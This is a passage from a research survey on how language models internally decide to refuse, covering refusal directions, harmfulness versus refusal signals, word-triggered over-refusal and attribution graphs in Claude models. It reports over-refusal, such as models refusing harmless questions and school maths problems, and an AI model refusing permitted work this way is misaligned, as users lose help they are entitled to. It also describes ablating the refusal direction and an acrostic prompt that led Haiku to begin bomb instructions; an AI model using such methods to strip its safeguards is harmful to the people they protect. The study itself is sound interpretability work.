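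Another stated limit is that the method describes averages and can't interpret single prompts. This matters for the first of the four tests, which requires two options in the same forward pass. Suppose a model's state contained only one of the two correct paths, picked at random, and the model then worked out its answer from scratch, writing the other path half of the time. Its state would contain the unused path in half of the puzzles and never the decoy, so the ratio would be well above 1 even though the model never held both paths at once. That seems a strange way for a network to work, but the published ratios don't rule it out.

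### A trace left over from reading the puzzle

A more likely rival explanation is that the trace comes from reading the puzzle and plays no part in choosing an answer. The decoy controls for the fact that every node appears in the prompt, but unlike the correct paths, it never reaches node 2. The puzzle generator adds no side branches to node 2, so node 2's only neighbours are the last intermediate nodes of the two correct paths (nodes 5 and 7 in the simplified puzzle). A network that only marked the nodes listed next to "2" would therefore contain information about both correct paths and none about the decoy.

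This could account for much of the result. In a separate measurement on short puzzles, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the state contains more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, and they suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. In the long puzzles, the average covers four nodes, one of which is next to the goal. If the state contained 2.8 times as much information about that node as about a decoy node, and nothing extra about the other three, the ratio would be $(2.8 + 3)/4 = 1.45$, the same as the ratio measured for the next-token model. The state does seem to contain information about several later nodes of the path the model goes on to write, so it probably does more than mark neighbours. But this doesn't show that the state also contains information about several later nodes of the unused path.

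A second kind of decoy, connected to node 2 but not to node 1, could test this explanation. If the state shared as much information with this decoy as with the unused path, the trace would reflect only closeness to the goal.

The training also favored keeping both paths available. Either path counted as a correct answer, and if both were equally common in the training data, the best prediction for the first intermediate node gives each path 50%. Sampling can then determine which path the model takes. Every answer also starts with "1", so the researchers measured the state one token before the two answers diverge, when neither path need have been chosen yet. The published ratio leaves out the path the model later takes, so it doesn't show whether the state shares more information with that path than with the other.

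The trace therefore partly meets the first test. It doesn't meet the second, because the researchers did not alter the information about the unused path and check whether the output changed. An experiment could replace that information with information from a puzzle in which the path is broken, and see whether the probability of the path's first node falls. The comparison with the decoy is slightly relevant to the third test, since whether a path is correct makes a difference, but mutual information doesn't measure how strongly the model favours an option. The fourth test doesn't really apply when both paths are equally good. To study it, researchers could give each connection a length, ask for the shortest path, and gradually change the lengths until a different path is shortest.

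### Predicting the answers a model might still reach

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) estimates which answers a model could have given. It takes a written solution, goes back to each token, lets the model continue from there many times, and records the final answers. In GPT-3.5, a single token sometimes moved the model from low to high confidence in an answer. The method uses only the model's outputs and can require generating millions of tokens for one solution.

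Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether the activations already contain this spread of answers. They trained linear probes to predict it from the activations of Llama-3.2 3B at a single token, using ten solutions to multiple-choice maths problems. They scored the probes by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted spread matches the actual one. The best layers scored about 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting only the most common answer.

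However, the probe might only be detecting what the text so far makes likely. A control applied the same kind of probe to the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read Llama's solutions. This second probe scored 0.19. Most of the information the probe uses is therefore in the text, but Llama's activations seem to add something. The difference in scores could also arise because Gemma is smaller and represents the problems less well. The test tokens came from the same solutions as the training tokens, which makes the task easier for both probes.

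Steering gives some causal evidence. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and selling it for 25.75 would give a 3% profit, which is the answer Llama had to find. Llama's final answer was uncertain until it wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss", after which it nearly always ended on a 3% loss. Steering it towards "3% profit" worked fairly well before the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across tokens, steering success correlated with the probability that Llama would reach the target answer without steering ($R = 0.57$).

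This finding fits the fourth test, as do the steering results on Maar and colleagues' neutral questions, but it would also happen if the state held only one unresolved quantity, such as whether the result is a profit or a loss. The word "loss" in the text may also explain the sudden drop, because the model can attend to it directly when processing later tokens. Zur and colleagues' steering experiment used only four problems, so it provides a promising method more than a general result.

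### Several words at once in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic researchers have looked at a much larger model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read words from the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a refined version of the logit lens. For each layer $\ell$, they estimate a matrix $J_\ell$ that describes how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ affects the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. They then apply the unembedding matrix $W_U$ as usual:

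$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The result ranks the words that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. The paper compares these representations with the contents of conscious access in humans, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) respond to that comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The narrower question of whether the model holds several options at once doesn't depend on the comparison.

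In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer" near the top. Across fourteen categories, the ranking of ten candidate answers in the lens correlated closely with their ranking in the output. When the researchers swapped the chosen item's direction for another item's, the new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials. So the activations rank several candidates before the model answers, and the directions behind the ranking affect the output.

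But "soccer", "rugby" and "tennis" in the lens could be one representation of sport with an emphasis on soccer, rather than separate options. Gurnee and colleagues also had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared in the lens's top 25 across all layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words shared a category, nearly all 80 appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category, which shows up in the lens as its members. Sonnet can represent two separate concepts at the same token when told to think about both, but the lens shows only a loose collection of words and can't reveal whether the model relates one concept to the other.

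In a task with a real choice, Sonnet read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and was told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the lens, "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two representations flipped the answer in both directions. This is good evidence that Sonnet passes the second and third tests, but not that it passes the first. The model may have compared the strategies earlier or in a form the lens misses, or the word "happy" may have activated "repeat" without any comparison.

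The experiment closest to the fourth test looks at how the model reads an ambiguous word. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a blend of the starting vectors for two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to the activations for one country or the other and switched sharply between them at a certain proportion.

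The output would switch sharply like this if the model compared the strengths of the two countries. But the blend strengthens one country exactly as much as it weakens the other, so the output would also switch sharply if the mechanism depended only on whether the first country's strength had passed a fixed level. Varying the two strengths independently would distinguish these explanations. The two countries are also competing interpretations of an input that never occurs in ordinary text, and a model could choose between interpretations this way without choosing between actions the same way.

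The lens can also show a conflict that the model doesn't express in its answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then prefilled the start of its answer with the option it had rejected. Right after the prefilled choice, the word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, much more than when they prefilled the preferred option or a factual error. Yet in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. "BUT" suggests that some trace of the earlier preference remained active, but it doesn't identify the preferred option or show that the model was still weighing it.

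## What a single refusal direction shows about the decision to refuse

There is often a reason to answer a doubtful request and a reason to refuse it, so a chat model's refusals should be a good place to look for an internal comparison. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found, in each, one direction in the residual stream that controls whether the model refuses. This is the best-known finding about refusals, and it seems to be evidence against such a comparison.

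Arditi et al. (2024) ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded activations at the last few tokens before the reply, which are part of the chat template (the fixed text between the user's message and the assistant's). For each layer and token position, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. From the resulting vectors, they kept the one that controlled refusals best while changing little else. Removing this direction from a model's activations stops most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

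Adding the refusal direction made Gemma 7B decline to list three benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous and strain the body. The direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have made the model start a refusal, which the model then completed with whatever reason fitted.

### One direction and many reasons

A model with a single refusal direction may still weigh options before it refuses. In the final layer, the difference between the logits of a token that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer always depends on a single direction, whatever the network computed beforehand.

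The direction that Arditi and colleagues found is more informative than this, because it lies in earlier layers and affects whole responses. It could still summarize several reasons. One of the invented models in the first section refuses with a strength of $3h - 2b$, where $h$ is the harm of a request and $b$ is the benefit of answering it. A researcher could switch this model's refusals on and off by changing that single number, even though it depends on both harm and benefit.

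The refusal direction is the difference between two averages, which is a single vector however many things differ between the groups, so it can't show how many considerations went into the decision. Suppose the harmful instructions have an average harm $h$ of 0.9 and an average benefit $b$ of 0.1, while the harmless ones average 0.1 and 0.8. In a model that considers only harm, a signal of $3h$ would average 2.7 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. In a model that also considers benefit, a signal of $3h - 2b$ would average 2.5 and −1.3. The groups differ clearly in both cases, so the method would find a refusal direction in both models. We can only tell the models apart by finding out which inputs determine the signal.

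### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The most obvious input is the model's recognition that a request is harmful. Researchers had often assumed that the refusal direction simply represents harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this assumption in three chat models by comparing two token positions. One is the last token of the user's instruction, and the other is the last token of the template, just before the reply. At both positions, the model has access to the whole request. But when the researchers left out the template tokens after the instruction, the models refused harmful instructions less often:

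| Model | Refusals with these tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

This suggests that some of the processing that turns a harmful request into a refusal happens at the template tokens. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a prompt without those tokens is unlike the dialogues the models were trained on, and that difference alone might weaken refusals.

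The stronger evidence comes from the models' mistakes. When a model behaves as intended, it refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal always go together. Zhao and colleagues first computed the average activation for each of these two groups. They then took harmful instructions that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, and measured which average each activation resembled more:

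$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

At the last token of the instruction, the model's activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, even for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the last template token, the activations grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

The second result is expected, because the model predicts the first word of its reply from that position. The first result matters more, because it shows that a model can have information about a request's harmfulness and still respond in a way that doesn't match it. For instance, when Llama-2 refused harmless requests, their harmfulness scores were clearly low, so the refusals did not come from an overall judgement that the requests were harmful.

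The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, and added each to the activations of harmless instructions. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2. The two directions also differ substantially, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. By comparison, activations for requests that the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

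Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion" task to find out whether the two directions cause refusals in different ways. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmful request was therefore a word of agreement, while the correct answer for a harmless one, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, was "No", which resembles a refusal.

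For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's replies from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The other two models gave similar results. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change how the model assesses the request, while the refusal direction mostly changes whether the reply sounds like a refusal. If the same is true of Gemma, which the researchers did not test, it probably started to refuse the yoga question and then filled in a reason.

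Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later tried to repeat the inversion result in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed success. A harmfulness direction flipped 33% of such judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that used vectors of matched size and random directions as a control.

Other work also finds that a model can recognise harm without refusing. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), strengthening a direction for recognising harm made a model's stories darker while its refusal rate stayed at 0%. The same change did cause refusals when prompts asked for instructions. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused less often when they handled requests through external tools, although harmfulness could still be read from their activations.

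Something other than the level of harm must therefore help determine whether a model refuses. It could be a consideration in favour of answering, or a simple condition such as whether the prompt looks like a chat request for instructions. The experiments support the third test for one option, refusal, which becomes more likely when the model represents more harm. They don't provide a rival option, because Zhao and colleagues' measure treats accepting and refusing a request as opposite ends of one scale.

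### From particular harms to a general refusal

Anthropic's attribution graphs show in more detail how a request leads to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas, but it was willing to advertise either product alone. So the refusal depended on the combination of the two products.

In the graph for a direct request for bomb-making instructions, features for "bomb" combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features for dialogue between a user and an assistant, these activate more general features for harmful requests and refusals. The general features promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

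To see whether this arrangement was specific to one prompt, the Anthropic team estimated the connections between features across many texts. A general "harmful request" feature received input from features for particular harms, such as hidden backdoors in software. The features for particular harms were mostly active on the kind of text used in pretraining, whereas the general ones were typically active when a user made a harmful request to an assistant. In graphs the team computed for 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen strongly interconnected features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. Their outputs fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests a mechanism more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

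Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The team hypothesizes that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general features that trigger a refusal. Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo-3, whose developer also released intermediate versions, are consistent with this hypothesis. The refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model. By contrast, the model's representation of moral content had formed almost completely by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning only rotated it by about 40 degrees.

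In OLMo-3, many components contribute to the single refusal direction. The attention head with the largest measured contribution to the refusal signal accounted for about 12% of the attention heads' total, and the top 67 heads accounted for 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of the signal. This suggests that a single direction need not come from a single simple mechanism, although dozens of heads could still be passing on the same piece of information.

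Haiku's hierarchy does well on half of the third test, because the strength of the refusal depends on what the request is about, through features that represent particular harms. But the features the team describes all favour refusing, so they show how a model could accumulate reasons to refuse, not what reasons to answer, if any, it weighs against them.

### Cones and redundant directions

Other researchers have questioned whether there is only one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimisation method to search for directions by their effects on refusals, instead of averaging over prompts. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of directions that control refusals. They describe these regions as cones:

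$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\middle|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The vectors $b_1, \ldots, b_N$ are perpendicular to one another, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights should also control refusals. These mixtures form a cone, which for two vectors is the quarter of a plane between them. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions and checked each by sampling 256 directions from it. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the least effective directions became weaker as the number of dimensions increased, especially in the smaller models.

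Perpendicular directions can still influence each other, because later layers combine them in nonlinear ways. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one such direction, the activations in later layers expressed the other less strongly. They therefore set a stricter standard, "representational independence", which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. They found several directions that nearly met this standard and still affected refusals, though the effects weakened as they added more directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusals.

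That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers trained all the directions to produce the same target answers, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Independent mechanisms could also carry the same information, so a model with many ways to produce a refusal may not have many reasons for one. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two ways of selecting neurons that matter for refusals. The selections overlapped by only 3 to 6%, but researchers could use either to make a model refuse.

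In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusals made for different reasons by computing separate directions for 11 categories, including help with crime, hate speech, requests with missing information and requests that exceed the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the other kinds.

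Adding any of the 11 directions made this model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse, but also at least 93% of the benign ones. The wording of the refusals varied more across directions than their frequency did. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while the one for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions exert the same control over whether the model refuses, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how it refuses.

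The refusal rates are similar partly because the steering was so strong. When nearly every response is a refusal, differences between directions have little room to appear. A cosine similarity of 0.5 is also substantial in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions would have a similarity close to 0. At 0.5, adding a vector of length 100 along one direction also moves the activation by $100 \times 0.5 = 50$ along the other. This shared component may be enough to explain why the different directions seem to act as a single control on refusal.

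Removing a direction is more informative here. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise finds a dominant direction shared by safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge. Representations derived from safety refusals generalise better to knowledge refusals than the reverse. These results may mean that circuits like the one behind Haiku's default apology for unfamiliar names share a late stage with safety refusals but have different inputs.

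*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) partly restores the original claim. The researchers measured the smallest number of directions needed to control refusals reliably in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For safety refusals, one direction was enough, and using two, three or five added little. Three methods of computing the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. But when a model was instructed to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions did not give reliable control. Part of this difference may come from the method, because they computed the safety directions from requests and the directions for refusing everything from complete responses.

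The cones and the single direction are compatible. Wollschläger and colleagues show that many different directions can each control refusals, and Wang and colleagues show that one at a time is enough to control safety refusals. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) extends the finding beyond transformers, reporting a matching direction that controls refusals in a state-space model, a type of network that processes text without attention.

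The number of refusal directions is weak evidence about whether a model weighs harm against benefit, because a single direction could combine the two and five directions could all respond only to harm.

### What changes the refusal signal

Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment addresses the inputs directly. It used 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3 that led to opposite moral judgements. In each pair, Reblitz-Richardson transferred activations from one request to the other and measured the change in two signals just before the reply, one for refusing and one for judging something morally wrong. Restricting the transfer to directions that represent moral content then showed how much of each change came from that content:

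| Moral directions transferred | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As the transfer widened, the signal for moral judgement kept drawing on more of the moral content, while the refusal signal levelled off. Transferring a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as any wider transfer. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on perceived harm and hardly at all on the broader moral content the model uses to judge right and wrong.

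The evidence for this contrast is weak. With only 42 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference between the two signals includes zero, running from −0.07 to 0.39. In one test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests, which leaves little refusal behaviour to explain.

Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral content accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so its refusals seem to depend on much more than a harm signal. Removing Llama's refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.60, whereas in OLMo-3 accuracy fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion. Refusal directions that are found in the same way and have the same effect can evidently have different inputs in different models.

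Even in OLMo-3, about three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions. The single harm direction also lies mostly outside them, so some of that remainder presumably reflects harm too. The experiment doesn't identify the rest, which could include the form of the request, its topic or the usefulness of an answer.

### Whether models represent a benefit of answering

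None of these studies found that the model represents a benefit of complying and weighs it against harm, but their experiments were not designed to find this. Arditi and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues all contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, and Reblitz-Richardson measured harm and moral content. Typical test requests, such as one for text that "viciously bullies a child", have no legitimate benefit that could vary. If a model did represent benefit, the standard method might combine it with harm in the refusal direction unnoticed, as in the calculation with $3h - 2b$.

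The closest evidence of a tendency opposing refusal comes from Haiku. When a prompt got it to spell out "bomb" from the first letters of other words, Haiku began to give instructions before it broke off. The Anthropic team describes two competing tendencies, one to refuse and one to complete the explanation. Just after Haiku had started the explanation, its next word had about a 5% chance of beginning a refusal. This looks more like rival options than anything in the work on refusal directions. But the tendency to continue seems to have come from grammar and consistency with the text so far, not from how useful an answer would be.

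To distinguish a model that weighs harm against benefit from the harm detector in the first section, researchers need to change a request's benefit without changing its apparent harm. They could do this using the two token positions from Zhao and colleagues. They would write pairs of requests about dangerous doses of a medicine, with one request in each pair starting with an explanation that the answer is for a hospital leaflet. They would keep only the pairs whose harmfulness signals are equal at the last token of the instruction, then compare the refusal signals at the last token of the template.

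Suppose the harm $h$ is 0.5 in both requests and the explanation raises the benefit $b$ from 0.25 to 1. A refusal signal of $3h$ would stay at 1.5, while a signal of $3h - 2b$ would fall from 1 to −0.5. If the signal fell, the explanation might still have affected refusals in some other way, so the next step would be to find the representation of benefit and change it directly.

Even that would show only that the model combines reasons for and against answering. To show that it represents two options, researchers would also need to find a representation of answering that is distinct from a low value along the refusal direction. They could then test whether making the answer more beneficial strengthens that representation while the refusal signal stays the same.

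## Whether refusals respond to harm or to alarming words

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers call this over-refusal. Finding a refusal direction doesn't show what in a request causes the model to refuse.

The two main hypotheses correspond to the harm detector and the cue trigger from the first section. If a model responds to harm, it should answer a harmless request that sounds dangerous and refuse a harmful one that sounds harmless. If certain words or phrases trigger refusals directly, the model should refuse the first request and answer the second.

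A single mistake can't show whether a model's refusals respond to harm or to alarming words, because a model that detects harm can still misclassify harmless requests as harmful and harmful ones as harmless. If it fails to detect the harm in a request, it will answer. To support the hypothesis that refusals respond to alarming words, researchers need to show that wording changes refusals even when the harm stays the same.

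Models that are better at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 models. Both hypotheses can explain this, since safety training might make a model either refuse at a lower level of apparent harm or react to more words.

### Ordinary wording learned from harmful requests

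Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, but most harmful requests also contain plenty of harmless language. For example, someone who wants a fake testimonial video might write "Can you help me" and "create a video". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models learn to associate this harmless language with refusing too, so a phrase can trigger a refusal without sounding alarming.

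To find such refusal triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harmful content and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it. They then produced versions less and less similar to the original. The least similar version of this request only asks how to obtain documents safely from an office.

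The table shows how often two models refused these harmless requests before and after safety training in which the harmful examples had 20% of the weight. The Llama-3 model was an "uncensored" version that refused very few requests before this training.

| Model | Harmless request | Refusals before training | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Closest to the harmful original | 3.6% | 71.4% |
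| Llama-3 8B | Most distant | 2.0% | 45.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | Closest to the harmful original | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | Most distant | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals increased more for the closest versions in both models, by 68 points compared with 43 in Llama-3 and by 45 compared with 29 in Llama-2. The trigger account predicts this, but a harm detector that had become too sensitive could produce the same pattern, because the closest versions also sound more suspicious. For example, opening a filing cabinet suggests theft more than obtaining documents does.

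Xue and colleagues also compared Llama-2's activations on ordinary user requests with those on the triggers, after training the model only on refusals. At the final token, from layer 15 onwards, activations on the requests it refused were closer to those on the triggers than activations on the requests it answered.

This finding is weaker than it looks. After the safety training, the model refused about 95% of the triggers, and activations just before a reply partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Two requests could therefore have similar activations because the model refuses both, even if it does so for different reasons. Comparing activations from before the safety training would avoid this problem.

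Xue and colleagues' attempt to reduce over-refusal provides better evidence. Safety training usually includes harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. They compared about 22,000 such examples from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, with 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful training requests. The Llama-3 model refused 57% of ordinary user requests and 96% of school maths problems when trained with Alpaca, compared with 21% and 1% when trained with the rewrites.

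School maths problems contain no harm, so the 96% figure is hard to explain as a response to harm. The model trained on the rewrites still refused most harmful requests, though on one benchmark it complied with 8% of them, compared with 1% for the Alpaca version. It had apparently learned, at least in part, to separate harm from the wording around it. But these were small models with narrow safety training, and the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models.

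### How much a single word changes refusals

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of individual words on eight open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, with up to 27 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added an unrelated word with a harmful association to the end of each of 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

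They also checked whether Qwen3.5-4B, the model they studied most closely, could tell that the word didn't belong, by asking it in a separate chat to name the word that had been inserted by accident. Even on requests where it could do so reliably, adding the word at the end raised refusals by 33 points.

When the researchers added the ten words with the strongest effect to harmless requests, refusals rose by 37 points. The words themselves could have triggered the refusals. But in nearly all of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, so it may have read the longer text as a different and more harmful request, which a model that detects harm should refuse.

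Replacing a word with a synonym largely avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful association. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing a neutral word instead changed refusals by at most 2 points. Both replacements left the request nearly the same, so this is good evidence that wording itself affects refusals. It isn't conclusive, because language models rather than people checked that the meaning was preserved, and few synonyms mean exactly the same thing.

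Replacing the most influential word also lowered refusals of harmful requests, by 8 to 23 points. For about a quarter of these requests, the word had no suitable synonym because it named the harm itself. As the cue-trigger hypothesis predicts, milder wording reduced refusals, but the limited size of the effect suggests that the models also respond to something else.

The team then looked for what alarming words have in common inside the models. They combined 96 requests with 24 pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden", and compared the activations just before the reply. In Qwen3.5-4B, almost all the alarming words shifted the activations in a similar direction. When the researchers added 1.5 times a model's average shift to its activations, refusals rose by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting the same amount after inserting an alarming word removed 41% to 92% of the extra refusals. Random directions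 of the same length had almost no effect.

Many alarming words therefore seem to affect refusals through a shared signal. This signal became dominant only at the end of the prompt, and late MLPs wrote most of it. At the position of the word itself, the activations mostly reflected which word it was and barely predicted refusal, so the signal doesn't look like a simple switch attached to each word.

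The effect of a word also depended on the request. Zhang and colleagues ranked 71,583 words by how far each one shifted Qwen3.5-4B towards refusing. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile when they added it to harmless requests that the model tended to refuse, but only at the 70th when they added it to requests it readily answered. The correlation between the two full rankings was just 0.32, and it should have been much higher if each word had a fixed effect. The words seem to contribute to an assessment that also depends on the rest of the request.

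### Bleach and ammonia in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku's refusal to advertise cleaning with bleach and ammonia together is the best-documented example of a refusal that responds to harm. Haiku would advertise either product alone, so neither word can have triggered the refusal by itself.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produces the "I" that opens its refusal. In the graph, features for the two products activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. As in the graph for the bomb-making request, these danger features combine with features for dialogue to activate features for harmful requests and refusals, which promote "I".

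The graph also contains features for warning the user, but the refusal and the assistant role both inhibit them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that safety training made refusal such a strong default that it suppresses a warning that would otherwise be appropriate.

They tested this account by suppressing three groups of features in turn:

| Features suppressed | Haiku's response |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | An advertisement, with a warning later on |
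| Harmful requests | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Dialogue between user and assistant | An immediate warning |

Suppressing the danger features weakened both the refusal and the warning features, so Haiku complied. It eventually added a warning because the researchers had not suppressed anything at the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own reply. When they suppressed the features for harmful requests, Haiku no longer refused but still took the danger into account. Suppressing the dialogue features removed the default refusal, so the warning was no longer inhibited.

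These results suggest that refusal passes the second and third tests. A representation of a specific danger causes the refusal, and the danger is a good reason to refuse. Warning was a competing response, since the warning features were active and took over once the refusal was gone. But the danger is a reason for both refusing and warning, and training seems to have determined which the model usually does. Nothing in the graph represents a reason to write the advertisement.

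Haiku may still be responding to the two words together, as a longer cue, because texts that mention both often warn against mixing them. One could test this by asking for an advertisement that tells customers never to mix bleach and ammonia. This request contains both words but promotes safety. Haiku should write the advertisement if it responds to harm and refuse if it responds to the pair of words.

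Another experiment on Haiku provides further evidence that a single word doesn't trigger refusals. The researchers used the prompt that got the model to spell out "bomb" from the first letters of other words, and strengthened a feature for bomb-making just after Haiku had written the word. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Strengthening general features for the word "bomb" never made refusal the most likely response, although it raised the probability of refusal to 6% in one case.

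The same example shows how a harm detector can fail. Haiku began to answer because it had apparently not yet connected the bomb with the request to make one. It responded to the harm it had detected so far, which was less than the actual harm.

The evidence that harm is the main cause of refusals extends beyond Haiku. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026, preprint) reports a controlled comparison in which refusals depended mainly on harm, though alarming wording also caused some refusals of harmless requests.

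### How harm and wording can both matter

The two hypotheses are compatible, because harm and wording can each contribute to the same decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's score for refusing is $2.5h + 1.5c$, where $h$ is the harm of the request and $c$ is 1 if the wording is alarming and 0 otherwise. The score for answering is always 2. After a softmax, the probabilities of refusing are:

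| Request | Bland wording | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless ($h = 0$) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Harmful ($h = 1$) | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Changing only the wording has an effect of 26 points, compared with 50 points for changing only the harm. A researcher who ran just one of these tests might conclude that the model reacts only to words, or only to harm, and would miss part of the mechanism.

In this example, wording bypasses the assessment of harm, but it could also influence that assessment. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes borderline requests that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B answered. One of them, about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, activated a feature for infectious disease, which pushed the model towards refusing. A few words can evidently activate the representation of a particular harm even if the user has no harmful purpose.

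Using words as evidence of harm is often sensible. A request that mentions a bomb is more likely to be harmful than one that mentions a garden, and a careful human reader would consider that too. This use of words becomes a shortcut when a word still makes refusal more likely after the rest of the request has ruled out the harm.

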